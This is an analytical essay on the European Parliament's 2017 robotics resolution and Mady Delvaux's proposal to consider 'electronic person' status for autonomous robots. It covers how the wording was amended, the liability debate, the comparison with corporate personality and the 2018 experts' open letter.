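# Mady Delvaux's proposal to consider "electronic person" status for autonomous robots

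## The 2017 resolution and how its paragraph on electronic persons was written

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. A robot with this status would itself be responsible for making good the damage it caused. The request is in point 59(f) of the Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a long resolution that also covers research funding, codes of ethics for engineers, driverless cars, medical robots, drones and employment. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through committee and the full chamber.

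Press reports soon recast the proposal as a plan for robot rights. By then the wording had changed a good deal from Delvaux's first draft, and nearly every change had made it narrower or more tentative.

### Delvaux and the working group

Delvaux had no technical training. She told Weng, in *A European perspective on robot law*, that she was "not a scientist" but new technologies fascinated her. She had studied Latin, Greek and French and taught until 1989, when she entered politics. In Luxembourg she held ministerial posts covering social security, transport, telecommunications and education, and she joined the European Parliament in 2014.

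Delvaux lobbied for a working group on robotics, and the Committee on Legal Affairs set one up on 20 January 2015. Its members came from that committee and from the committees on industry, the internal market and employment. They consulted outside experts and drew heavily on RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project on robotics and the law. The group's main task was to draft civil law rules, which govern claims between private parties. *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study that Parliament commissioned, credits the group with the draft report of 31 May 2016. The text that bears Delvaux's name was therefore partly collective work from the start, although she answered for it in public.

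### What Parliament could ask for

The Commission normally holds the sole right to propose EU legislation, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows Parliament, by a majority of all its members, to request a proposal. The Commission may refuse but must give its reasons. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) accordingly listed Delvaux's text as a "legislative initiative report". In the draft, she asked for a directive, a type of EU law that member states carry out through their own legislation.

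The resolution could not make any robot a legal person. The Commission would first have had to write a legislative proposal, which Parliament and the national governments would then have had to agree on. Commentators sometimes overlooked this. Lexing's *Pour ou contre un statut juridique pour les robots?* (2018), an article on the legal debate in France, opens by attributing the electronic-person proposal to the Commission, which had received the request from Parliament.

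### The legal terms

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own assets, and sue or be sued. Human beings have it as natural persons, and companies have it as legal persons. Robots don't have it under current law, so anyone harmed by one has to claim against a human being or a company.

Which human or company must pay depends on the liability rule. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. Under an ordinary fault rule, the pedestrian must show that somebody was careless, such as the firm running the robot or the engineer who tested it. Under strict liability, the pedestrian must show only that there was damage and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. The person whom the law designates then has to pay, even if they were not careless.

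The resolution also mentions a "risk-management approach", which places liability on the person best able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects, again whether or not that person was negligent. In the example this might be the delivery firm, which chooses the routes and can take a faulty machine off the street. Electronic person status would make the robot itself another possible defendant, but the pedestrian could recover from it only as much money as was available to pay the claim.

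In paragraph 1, Parliament asked the Commission to define "smart autonomous robots" by several characteristics. Such a robot gains its autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, adapts its behaviour to that environment, has at least a minor physical support and is not alive in the biological sense. Learning from experience is an optional criterion. Even a highly capable program would fall outside this definition if it had no physical support.

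### The draft of May 2016

Delvaux's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) raised the question of legal status in its recitals, the "whereas" clauses that give a resolution's reasons. According to Recital S, it was "more and more urgent" to settle whether robots should have a legal status. Recital T listed the existing categories that a robot might fit (natural person, legal person, animal, object) and the alternative of a new category with its own "rights and duties". Both recitals reflected the worry that existing rules might leave nobody answerable for what a self-learning machine does.

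The proposal itself came in paragraph 31, where Delvaux asked the Commission to explore "all possible legal solutions" when it assessed the impact of a future law. She gave six examples:

- (a) compulsory insurance, on the model of cars, which producers or owners would have to take out;
- (b) a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covered, which could also carry out financial operations "in the interests of the robot";
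- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users, so that victims could claim for damage to property only up to the amount in the robot's fund, with no such cap on other kinds of damage;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, and between a one-off fee and regular contributions;
- (e) a registration number linking each robot to its fund, in an EU register open to anyone who dealt with the robot;
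- (f) a specific legal status, under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become electronic persons.

Besides a guarantee for victims, point (b) named financial operations including investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services. Together, (b) and (f) outlined a robot that could earn money, hold it in a fund and pay its debts from it. But the fund and the legal status do not depend on each other. Makers and owners can pay into a pool for victims, and a register can show who contributed, without the robot being a legal person.

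Electronic persons were a marginal part of the draft. Paragraph 27 made strict liability the rule for damage caused by robots. The annex, which set out what the requested law should contain, repeated that rule and added compulsory insurance backed by a fund, but contained nothing on electronic personality. In her explanatory statement, Delvaux wrote of "eventually" clarifying the legal capacity or status of robots, but her only examples of solutions for the Commission to study were the insurance scheme and the fund. For the near term, the draft proposed a liability and insurance scheme, with point (f) as one more possibility for the Commission to look at.

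### Delvaux's amendments to her own draft

Committee members tabled more than 380 amendments in the autumn of 2016. Delvaux herself tabled 19 amendments to the file, several of which concern legal status. Rapporteurs often amend their own drafts to correct them or to compromise with other groups.

In Amendment 100, Delvaux deleted recital S's closing clause about the urgent "fundamental question" of legal status. Her version still called for rules on how a machine could be held "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), the first volume of the committee's amendments, prints the old and new wording side by side.

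The most convenient record of the later amendments is Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's data. Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)* runs deleted and inserted words together without marking either, which makes some of the changes hard to reconstruct. The site's page for the whole procedure helps because it leaves out deleted words. On that page, the text of amendment 343, on the compensation fund, ends just before "in the interests of the robot". Delvaux evidently deleted at least that phrase, and with it the suggestion that a robot has interests that money could serve.

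She also changed the main liability rule. Amendment 312 dropped strict liability as the general rule and left the Commission to choose between strict liability and risk management after an in-depth evaluation. Amendments 314 and 315 added the definitions of the two approaches given above.

Amendment 351 is the most important amendment for electronic persons. It added to point (f) a promise to update the law once robots became more autonomous than anyone could "reasonably" predict at the time. Parltrack shows the old wording on electronic persons directly after this new clause, so it is unclear whether Delvaux meant to replace that wording or put the clause in front of it. If she meant to replace it, she was ready by October 2016 to take electronic persons out of her own report. Otherwise, she only added a condition about timing.

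The procedure page supports the second reading. It omits the words that Delvaux deleted in amendments 100 and 303 and cuts amendment 343 short at the deletion, but it prints amendment 351 in full, including the reference to electronic persons. Delvaux may also have just been moving the new clause, which was in paragraph 25 of the draft and was removed from there by amendment 303. However, she could have moved it to replace the text already in the new location, and a website's layout is weak evidence of a rapporteur's intentions. This evidence does not establish whether she tried to withdraw the idea or stood by it unchanged.

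Jean-Marie Cavada, a French liberal, appears to have proposed deleting point (f). Parltrack's *Activities of Jean-Marie CAVADA related to 2015/2103(INL)* shows his amendment 349 as blank, which is how the site also displays deletions that the official volume confirms. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, wanted the Commission only to assess the "positive and negative aspects" of a legal status, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)*. Gilles Lebreton, from France, proposed deleting recitals S and T.

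### What the committee changed

The committee followed none of these proposals in full. Genethique's *European Parliament* (2017), a critical account on a bioethics news site, traces the new wording to "compromise amendment 47". Political groups negotiate compromise amendments to replace competing amendments on the same point. The new wording became paragraph 59(f) of Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), and the plenary later adopted that paragraph unchanged.

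| | Draft, May 2016: 31(f) | Committee, January 2017, and plenary, February 2017: 59(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | None given | "in the long run" |
| Robots concerned | "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" | The same |
| Content of the status | "specific rights and obligations", including making good any damage | Responsibility for making good any damage |
| Wider use | Electronic personality for robots that make "smart autonomous decisions" or deal independently with third parties | "Possibly" the same, without the word "smart" |

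The largest change is the removal of "specific rights and obligations". The draft listed paying for damage as one obligation among other rights and obligations that it did not specify. In the committee's version, the status consists only of the obligation to pay for damage. A robot that owes compensation needs something to pay with, so the status would still have to include some minimal capacity, but the committee did not explain what that capacity would be.

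The qualifications "in the long run" and "possibly" limit the proposal less than they might seem to. "In the long run" sets no date or technical threshold, though it echoes the clause about future robots in amendment 351. "Possibly" applies only to the second half of the sentence, on robots that make decisions or deal with others independently. The French version quoted by Lexing is even looser, calling this extension "envisageable", or conceivable.

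The committee also toned down the recitals. Delvaux had written that the autonomy of robots "makes the ordinary rules on liability insufficient", and she kept those words in amendment 100. The final recital only raises the question of whether the ordinary rules are sufficient, in wording very close to amendment 101 by Tadeusz Zwiefka and Therese Comodini Cachia, who followed the file for the centre-right. In the recital on legal categories, the committee kept the possibility of a new category but removed the list of persons, animals and objects and the mention of rights and duties.

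In point (b), the committee removed the fund's second purpose, the financial operations, but left the "not only" that had introduced it. The adopted text therefore refers to ensuring that a fund would "not only" guarantee compensation, without giving a second purpose.

### The words around 59(f)

Two other passages limit what Parliament was asking for. One is the opening of paragraph 59, which applies to all the points below it. There Parliament called on the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of possible legal solutions, and electronic personality is the last of the six listed in the adopted text. The Commission could have complied in full by studying the status and rejecting it. Lexing's statement that the resolution "pushes" for the creation of a legal personality for robots is stronger than the text supports.

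The other passage is paragraph 56. Delvaux's draft proposed that the more a robot could learn or act autonomously, the less responsibility other parties should bear, while a longer "education" should increase the responsibility of its "teacher". The adopted paragraph drops the provision for reducing responsibility and makes the trainer more responsible as either the robot's autonomy or the length of its training increases. It ends by placing responsibility with a human, not a robot, "at least at the present stage".

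The committee chose to include that reservation. One committee amendment, number 324, would have placed responsibility "always" with a human and "never" with a robot. Had the committee adopted it unchanged, paragraph 56 would have contradicted paragraph 59(f). The reservation makes the two consistent, since humans are responsible for robots now and the Commission is to examine whether that should change for some robots later. Opponents of electronic personhood could fairly object that this left the option open, but the resolution clearly did not ask for existing machines to be held liable.

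### The votes

The Committee on Legal Affairs adopted the report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The plenary debated it on 15 February and voted the next day.

Parliament's own publications give different results for the plenary vote. The press release gives 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. The Legislative Observatory, Parliament's database of procedures, gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions, and Parltrack reproduces that count. All three figures differ, as do the totals (604 and 609), so an error in one figure cannot explain the discrepancy. Members also held a series of recorded votes on parts of the report that day, and one of the counts may come from one of those instead of the final vote. The resolution passed on either count, with about three quarters of the votes cast for or against it in favour. Both counts also exceed the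 376 votes needed for a majority of Parliament's 751 seats, which Article 225 requires.

The plenary left point 59(f), on electronic persons, unchanged but removed other text. It cut point 59(g), the next item in the committee's list, which apparently concerned a way for consumers to claim compensation collectively from manufacturers, an idea from amendment 338. It also cut the passage on a general basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which Delvaux had wanted member states to consider "seriously" in her draft.

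Along with the passage on basic income, the plenary dropped a recital warning that robots might take over much human work without replacing the lost jobs, and suggesting that a tax on robots' work be examined. Delvaux had written the core of that warning in her draft. In amendment 27 she had balanced it with a sentence on how technology had raised employment over the past 200 years. The plenary kept that sentence.

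The disappointment Delvaux voiced after the plenary vote was about jobs and basic income. In an interview that the European Parliament (2017) first published on the day of the committee vote, she had argued that if many people lost their jobs to robots, society would have to secure them a decent life, and that member states should think about how.

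## Delvaux's comparison with the legal personality of companies

Delvaux defended electronic personality as a way to compensate people harmed by robots, and she compared it to the legal personality of companies. Her premise was that, under existing law, a self-learning robot could injure someone without anyone being liable.

### The gap in the liability rules

The European Parliament set out this claim in the recitals of its resolution. According to recital AD, existing rules work when the victim can trace the harm to a specific human, such as the maker, operator, owner or user, who could have foreseen and avoided it. Recital AH concerns the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which requires makers to pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. The victim must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, and Parliament read the directive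 as covering only manufacturing defects. According to recital AI, robots that learn from their own experience will behave in partly unforeseeable ways.

Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example has learned over several months to save time by cutting close to a blind corner, and it hits a pedestrian there. The maker shows that the robot left the factory in good order, and the delivery firm shows that it maintained and supervised the robot properly. The pedestrian can prove neither negligence nor a defect. In recital AF, Parliament concluded that the traditional rules "will not suffice" when a robot takes autonomous decisions, because they would not make it possible to identify who has to pay.

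That conclusion is too strong. In recital AD, Parliament acknowledged that makers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. The pedestrian would then need to prove neither negligence nor a defect, and it would not matter what the robot had learned or whether anyone could have foreseen it. In recital AH, Parliament obscured this point by questioning whether "strict liability" is sufficient while describing the directive, which requires a defect. The gap exists under rules that require fault or a defect, and lawmakers could close it by making a human or a company strictly liable.

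### Three interviews

Delvaux first explained the idea in July 2016, in an answer to Weng that did not mention companies. Weng had asked why intelligent robots might need a new legal status, and Delvaux replied with a question: "Should the owner still be liable for damage caused by his smart robot?" She said an e-personality could be "a possible way forward" for robots with more advanced intelligence and the ability to learn. But she thought lawmakers should deal with self-driving cars and drones first, and that the status could be an option "in a second step".

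Delvaux made the comparison in an interview that Parliament published in January 2017, on the day of the committee vote. The English text appears in EU Reporter's *Rise of the #robots*. She said one option was a "limited" e-personality, "at least where compensation is concerned". This was "similar to what we now have for companies", she said, "but it is not for tomorrow". She said rules were needed immediately for robots already on the market or likely to reach it within ten to fifteen years.

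The English text also explains in brackets that corporate personality "enables firms to sue or be sued". This editor's gloss does not appear in the French version, the European Parliament's *Mady Delvaux : « Un cadre légal en matière de robotique est nécessaire »* (2017). The difference matters because the power to sue is a right against other people, and Delvaux had spoken only of compensation. The French wording of the comparison is also slightly stronger than the English, since the status would follow the "même principe" (same principle) as that of companies.

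Delvaux explained the comparison most fully in Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (April 2018). She said the status would work "a little bit like the legal personality of companies". If a robot caused an accident and its autonomy meant that "no one can be held liable", the status could serve "to raise a fund for victims". She credited this idea to several experts, including Andrea Bertolini, a law professor at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, and Alain Bensoussan, a technology lawyer in Paris.

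Her emphasis had changed since 2016, when she asked Weng whether it was fair to make the owner pay. In 2018 she was concerned with a victim whom nobody had to compensate. These were short answers to interviewers, and she may have had both problems in mind throughout. Her 2018 answer is also narrower than paragraph 59(f), which does not limit the status to accidents for which nobody else is liable.

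In the 2018 version, the robot's fund would be a last resort, and how often victims needed it would depend on the liability rule. If makers were strictly liable, somebody would be liable for almost every accident, so victims would need the fund mainly when the maker was bankrupt or impossible to find.

### The two experts

Bertolini said in Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* (2017) that he saw nothing in the nature of robots that gave reasonable grounds for treating them as persons. He took Parliament's notion to be "purely functional", a legal tool for registering, insuring and managing some devices, equivalent to the one used for companies. He thought it most relevant to "nonembodied AI", meaning software without a physical body, which the resolution's definition of a smart robot excludes.

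He also wanted to separate product safety from compensation, two aims that liability law usually pursues together. He considered technical standards the most effective way to make products safe. For compensation, he listed automatic funds and compulsory insurance, neither of which requires the robot to be a legal person. The article *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* takes a similar approach. It treats legal personhood as a possible way to simplify legal relations, which should be judged for each class of machine and does not imply any moral status.

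Bensoussan's model is closer to an actual company, because his robot would have an identification number, capital and a legal representative. In Planète Robots' *Vers les droits de l'homme* (2017), he proposed that the robot should in principle be liable to the victim, with only a presumption of liability if it had passed certification, backed by a suitable insurance scheme. He also wanted the law to recognise the "digital dignity" of robots, which has no counterpart in Delvaux's comparison.

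In Planète Robots' *Reflexions sur la personne robot* (2018), Bensoussan wrote that he had advocated legal personality for robots since 2013 and denied that it was meant to release makers from liability. A critic of the idea told Aimar in an interview that Bensoussan had influenced Delvaux's proposal.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a robot causes 30,000 euros' worth of injury and 60,000 euros' worth of property damage, and its fund holds 50,000 euros. The victim could recover at most 50,000 of the 90,000 euros from the fund.

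| Who is liable | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| The robot alone, from its fund | €50,000 | €40,000 |
| Humans for the injury, the robot's fund for the property | €80,000 | €10,000 |
| The manufacturer, under strict liability | €90,000 if it is solvent | Nothing |
| An insured owner or maker, with a policy limit of at least €90,000 | €90,000 | Nothing |

If the robot alone is liable and the injured person and the property owner are different people, they have to share the fund. If it is divided in proportion to their claims, the injured person would receive about 16,700 of the 30,000 euros due, and the property owner about 33,300 of the 60,000.

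The second arrangement is the closest to Delvaux's draft of May 2016, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which capped only claims for property damage. The adopted version of point (c) no longer spells out this distinction, but paragraph 52 rules out restricting compensation for non-property damage merely because a non-human agent caused it. This protects the size of the claim but does not ensure that anyone can pay it, so the injured person would still need a solvent human or company to claim against, or a larger fund.

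If the insurance policy in the example covered only 50,000 euros, it would also leave 40,000 unpaid. The liable owner or maker would still owe that amount, however, and the victim could pursue that party's other assets, whereas a robot has none once its fund is empty.

The cap on what humans pay comes from point (c) of the list, on limited liability, not from point (f), on electronic persons. Lawmakers could adopt either point without the other, but the comparison with companies makes it natural to combine them, because shareholders normally lose no more than they have invested. If lawmakers combined them, victims would bear any loss above the amount in the fund.

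### What a company has and a robot lacks

A company usually has property and income from which it can pay claims. Its human directors can buy more insurance or stop a dangerous activity. Courts can sometimes disregard its separate personality and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

A robot would have only what other people paid into its fund, especially once the committee had removed the draft's references to investments and payments for a robot's services. Bensoussan's human legal representative would manage the money but not provide it. A shrinking fund would not make a robot more careful. The prospect of paying can influence only the makers, owners and users who contribute, and they would have little reason to prevent accidents once they had paid a single fixed fee. Regular contributions that rose after an accident, as insurance premiums often do, would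 give them more reason.

A company may fail to compensate a victim fully even when it has human owners and directors. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a case before the Court of Appeals of New York, a man said that a negligently driven taxi had run him down and severely injured him. Seon Cab Corporation owned the taxi. According to his complaint, William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies, each with two cabs, and each cab apparently carried only the minimum insurance of 10,000 dollars. The complaint alleged that the companies shared financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages and were really one business.

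The majority held that Walkovszky's complaint did not justify making Carlton pay personally. New York law allowed people to form companies specifically to escape personal liability. Courts could pierce the veil to prevent fraud or "to achieve equity", but not merely because a company's assets and compulsory insurance were too small to cover the claim. The judges reasoned that otherwise thousands of drivers who each owned a single cab through a company would be personally liable too. They left it to the legislature to raise the required insurance if it was inadequate.

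Judge Keating dissented. He thought the owners had deliberately given the companies too little capital and continually drained their income to avoid paying for accidents that were bound to happen. In his view, the legislature had set the minimum to secure at least something from people who could not afford more, not to protect a profitable business that could afford more.

The court ruled only on whether the complaint was adequate. It left open whether the ten companies were liable for one another's debts and allowed Walkovszky to amend his claim against Carlton, which he did, so the decision does not show how much he finally recovered. It still shows that a court may refuse to hold the owners of a thinly funded company liable for its debts, even when they are known and within reach.

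A manufacturer with a thousand robots, each a separate person with its own small fund, would be structured much like Carlton's taxi business, except that lawmakers would have divided up the business themselves. They could avoid this by choosing one general fund for all smart robots, an option in point (d) of the resolution's list. A victim could then draw on contributions from the whole industry. But a general fund does not belong to any particular robot, so the robot's legal personality would contribute little to the payment.

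### Who would escape liability

Delvaux acknowledged the main objection in the interview with Leaders League, saying that consumer associations and experts feared companies would no longer be accountable for their products and might take bigger risks. She did not dismiss this as a misunderstanding, as she had just done with the criticism that robots would be treated like humans.

Legal scholars who oppose electronic personhood warn that businesses could use robots as "liability shields". A business could assign its riskiest work to robots that are legally separate from it and leave victims to claim from the robots' funds. Piercing the corporate veil might not help, because courts look for a person who controls the company, and an autonomous robot may have nobody directing it after it goes into service. The law has other sanctions for people who cannot pay, including prison, but these would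 be useless against a robot with no money.

The collapse of the International Tin Council illustrates the danger. The Council, created by a group of states, went into debt trading tin. When the price fell, it could not pay, and the British courts found no rule that would make the member states pay instead. The case mainly shows the danger of incomplete legislation. Lawmakers who created electronic persons could provide from the start that makers and owners remained liable for whatever the fund did not cover. The victims in the worked example would then lose nothing as long as those makers and owners were solvent, but the makers and owners would gain no limit on their liability.

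Consumer groups feared that manufacturers would pay too little, but Kaja Kallas raised a different objection when the European Parliament debated the report in February 2017. She argued that people could not be "active and empowered" if lawmakers shifted all responsibility "onto robots or manufacturers". She was objecting to strict liability as well as to electronic personality. She feared that users would have too little responsibility and that manufacturers would have so much that they would not risk investing in robots.

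Her point is reasonable where a user ignores instructions or trains a robot badly. It is weaker when applied to a passer-by, who has no control over the robot and no responsibility to give up. It also gives no reason to prefer either of the two approaches, since she thought both had the same fault.

Avila Negri (2021) made a more basic criticism in *Robot as Legal Person*, arguing that supporters of electronic personhood treat company law as if it worked without problems. Limited liability moves part of a business's risk onto outsiders, some of whom cannot protect themselves. A bank can negotiate better terms before it lends to a company, but people harmed by pollution from a mine had no chance to negotiate.

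The same distinction applies to robots. A business could check the proposed public register before dealing with a robot and refuse if the limit on the robot's liability was too low, but a pedestrian would learn of the limit only after the accident.

Avila Negri also rejected veil-piercing as a remedy, arguing that it keeps the abstract model of the legal person that caused the problem. This goes further than necessary, since a court that pierces the veil does get the victim paid. The New York decision supports the more modest objection that victims cannot count on a court to pierce it. Avila Negri was more persuasive in arguing that one legal status cannot suit surgical robots, delivery robots and companions for vulnerable people, because they cause different kinds of harm. Bertolini, who was open to the status, also wanted separate rules for different classes of machine.

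### Whether the fund needs the status

The best argument for electronic personality is that it could get victims paid faster. After an accident, a victim would look up the robot's registration number and bring one claim against one defendant, without first having to establish whether the designer, maker, owner or trainer was responsible. The robot's fund or insurer would pay and could then recover the money from whoever was at fault. If the fund was large enough and kept this right of recovery, victims would not have to wait for that dispute to be settled, and makers would not escape liability.

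Quick payment could leave the cause of an accident unknown. The critic interviewed by Aimar wanted investigators to pursue each accident until they found where the problem came from. A fund that could recover its money would have a financial reason to investigate. The European Parliament also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" recording their transactions and the logic behind their decisions, and investigators to have access to source code and input data when needed.

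None of this requires the robot to be a legal person. As Avila Negri pointed out, the law can set money aside for a purpose without creating a new person to own it. Lawmakers could let victims claim directly from an insurer or a fund, and use the registration number to identify which one. A fund with a duty to pay would be enough for the victims Delvaux described in 2018, whom nobody was liable to compensate.

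The status might be more useful for contracts. In recital AG, Parliament considered machines that choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and make agreements. If such a machine were a legal person, it could be a party to the agreement, and the other side could check its fund before signing, much as a supplier checks a company's finances. The second half of paragraph 59(f), on robots that interact independently with third parties, could cover such dealings. But in all three interviews, Delvaux explained electronic personality only in terms of damage and compensation.

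## Her denial that robots would get human rights, and the 2018 open letter

In her draft of May 2016, Delvaux asked the Commission to study a status that would give robots "specific rights and obligations". The committee removed those words in January 2017, but journalists kept quoting them, and many people thought the proposal was a plan to give robots human rights. Delvaux denied this several times. In April 2018, more than 150 experts nevertheless warned the Commission that the status could conflict with human rights law.

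### First reactions to the draft

Workplace Insight (2016), a news site about working life, predicted in June that the new legal entity would "grab all the headlines". It reported that robots' rights would include intellectual property in their inventions, which Delvaux had not proposed. In paragraph 10 of the draft, she had asked for criteria for when works produced by computers or robots qualify for copyright, and left open who would own the copyright.

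The robotics industry had a different complaint. According to Fortune (2016), Patrick Schwarzkopf of the VDMA, a German engineering association, expected the scheme to be bureaucratic and to hold back robotics. He told reporters that electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10. Robohub's *Law-abiding robots?* (2016) described the report as "far more sedate" than news stories about "electronic persons with rights", and as years away from any decision.

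The draft gave readers some reason to think of humanlike machines. In recital L, Delvaux applied Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to designers and makers until robots "become or are made self-aware", if they ever did. Parliament kept the reference to Asimov in the final resolution but dropped the one to self-awareness. But the code for robotics engineers in Delvaux's annex already treated "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents".

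### Nevejans's study for Parliament

Nathalie Nevejans, who teaches law at the University of Artois in France, argued against electronic person status in an October 2016 study for the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. She recognised that Delvaux's draft had a "simple operational objective", to make robots liable for what they did, and she did not accuse Delvaux of believing that robots were conscious. But she thought the status was the wrong way to achieve that objective, because every legal person needs a human being to act for it.

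Nevejans argued that if a human represents the robot, the electronic person is an elaborate fiction that achieves nothing. If nobody does, the robot has to act for itself in legal matters, which a machine without consciousness or will cannot do. She thought the draft leaned towards the second possibility, since it extended the status to robots that make decisions or deal with others independently.

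The first half of this argument would also apply to companies, which act through humans too, yet their separate personality still shields their owners from the company's debts. A robot with a human representative, as in Bensoussan's model, could shield its maker in the same way. The second half is sound for a machine that cannot manage a fund or instruct a lawyer, but lawmakers could address this problem by requiring a human representative.

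Nevejans also warned that the status would lead to unwanted rights. She asked whether a robot could refuse to cross a dangerous area, whether a farm robot could demand leave, and whether a care robot could demand a salary before looking after an elderly person. Nobody would have a reason to buy such machines. Two passages in the draft gave her warning some support, recital T on "rights and duties" and point (b) on payments to robots for their services. Neither went as far as her examples. A customer's payment into a robot's fund, for instance, does not entitle the robot to stop work without it. After the committee cut both passages, little in the text supported her warning.

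She preferred to compensate victims through insurance, perhaps combined with a fund, both of which were already in Delvaux's draft. She also wanted to ban the expression "robots' liability" because it implied that the robot itself was liable. The European Parliament's final resolution instead used "civil liability for damage caused by robots" in paragraphs 49 and 52.

Her remaining objection was to the word "person". She considered it "an error" to give that status to something neither living nor conscious. It would blur the line between people and machines, probably demote people to the rank of machines, and might revive the fear of artificial beings.

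### Reports of the committee vote

The committee adopted the narrower wording on 12 January 2017. MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* (2017) nevertheless quoted "specific rights and obligations" as part of what members approved. The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be 'electronic persons'* said the vote was to propose "granting legal status to robots". It also quoted the draft's claim that current rules were "insufficient", which the committee had turned into a question.

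These reporters may have had no newer text, since Delvaux's committee report is dated 27 January. But they could have learned the gist from Parliament's press release. *Robots*, a page on the website of the Catholic doctors' federation FIAMC, appears to reproduce that release. It describes the status as a long-term possibility that "should also be considered", with the purpose of clarifying responsibility for damage.

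Genethique had the amended version of the text but still asked in its headline whether Parliament was making robots "the equals of men". After the plenary vote, the law firm Pinsent Masons correctly reported in *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws* that members had asked policymakers to consider the plan.

### Delvaux's denials before the plenary vote

In the interview Parliament published on the day of the committee vote, Delvaux said that robots "are not human and will never be". The English version in EU Reporter shows that she was talking about vulnerable people who become attached to their care robots. She said such a robot might appear to show empathy but could not feel any. She had discussed legal status earlier in the interview and did not connect the two subjects.

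On 7 February 2017 Delvaux took questions on Facebook, some about robots' legal rights. EU Reporter's *#Robots take over the Parliament* quotes her as saying that the legislation was meant to improve life "for humans, not robots". The remark follows her comments on jobs, so it may not have been her answer to the questions about rights.

She was more direct when she opened the plenary debate on 15 February. According to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), she wanted to make clear that robots were not human, that there was no question of equating them with human beings, and that she intended to support Europe's robotics industry. She then presented strict liability and risk management as the two options for compensating victims. She did not mention electronic persons, so members did not hear the comparison with companies that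 would have explained her denial.

Several members attacked the status anyway. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, objected that "robots are not humans" and called any other view "pure science fiction". Therese Comodini Cachia, speaking for the centre-right, said the report was "prescriptive only on one element: robots are not human". Gilles Lebreton cited the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain for the view that humans have a spiritual existence that no artificial intelligence can match. Joëlle Mélin, from the same group as Lebreton, predicted that robots would soon have rights superior to those of fallible humans.

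Arne Gericke, a German conservative, called legal personality for robots a bioethical "no-go" and told Delvaux that she was proposing it despite her denials. As proof he read out most of point (f) as if it were a demand, leaving out the request for a study. He attributed it to paragraph 56, which in fact places responsibility with a human for now. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Socialist, pointed out that many kinds of company have legal personality and asked whether he had really read the report. Gericke answered that he wanted to stop a car from becoming a legal person and its manufacturer from escaping liability. He had moved from a bioethical objection to the one about who pays, which Delvaux's denial did not address.

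### The open letter

In spring 2018 the Commission was preparing its first strategy on artificial intelligence, and Nevejans feared it might include legal personality for robots. She wrote an open letter to prevent this. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates the letter to 5 April. Gizmodo counted 156 signatories from 14 countries, including the roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila. By 8 June the letter had 257 signatories, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), an article by a signatory on a Utrecht University site.

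The signatories wanted European rules on robots that centred on protecting users and third parties, but they objected to point (f). They rejected the premise that nobody could prove liability for damage caused by a self-learning robot. They attributed that premise to an "overvaluation" of what even the most advanced robots could do, a superficial understanding of machine learning, and science fiction.

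This is a fair criticism of recital AF, in which Parliament said that the traditional rules would not identify who must pay. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at Harvard who did not sign, told Gizmodo that cats also make autonomous decisions, but nobody holds them legally responsible.

The signatories then considered three existing legal models (the full text is in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*). They argued that modelling the status on natural persons would give a robot human rights, such as rights to dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship, and that this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

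James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, called this circular, since it amounts to saying that human rights for robots would violate human rights. He added that if the signatories meant that robots' rights might conflict with people's rights, the same is true of all rights. More fundamentally, Delvaux had not proposed this model. Her draft listed natural persons among the categories that robots might fit, but the committee had deleted the list more than a year before the letter.

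The signatories argued against the company model on the grounds that a company has human beings behind it "to represent and direct it" and a robot does not. Nevejans had made this argument in 2016, but she had also considered a robot with a human behind it and found the status pointless in that case. The letter omits that second step, so a critic could easily reply that the law could appoint someone to represent and direct the robot.

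The third model was the trust, in which a trustee holds and manages property for someone else's benefit. The signatories considered trusts too complex and too dependent on specialist skills, and thought they would not settle who is liable. They also objected that a trust would still need a human trustee. This seems to conflict with their complaint that a robot has no human behind it, but the two objections are consistent if the aim was to show that no existing model suits a robot acting entirely alone.

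Parliament had also raised the possibility of a new category with "its own specific features and implications". The signatories called legal personality inappropriate under any model, but they gave no separate argument against a new status designed for robots.

The letter revived the earlier misreading. Cuddy's (2018) Euronews article, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, reported the letter as a warning about "plans to grant robots legal status".

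### Delvaux's reply

Delvaux answered in a press release on 13 April 2018, which Hansens summarised for the news agency Agence Europe in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. She said that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. She complained that the experts had read only part of her report, and said that she herself preferred the risk-management approach.

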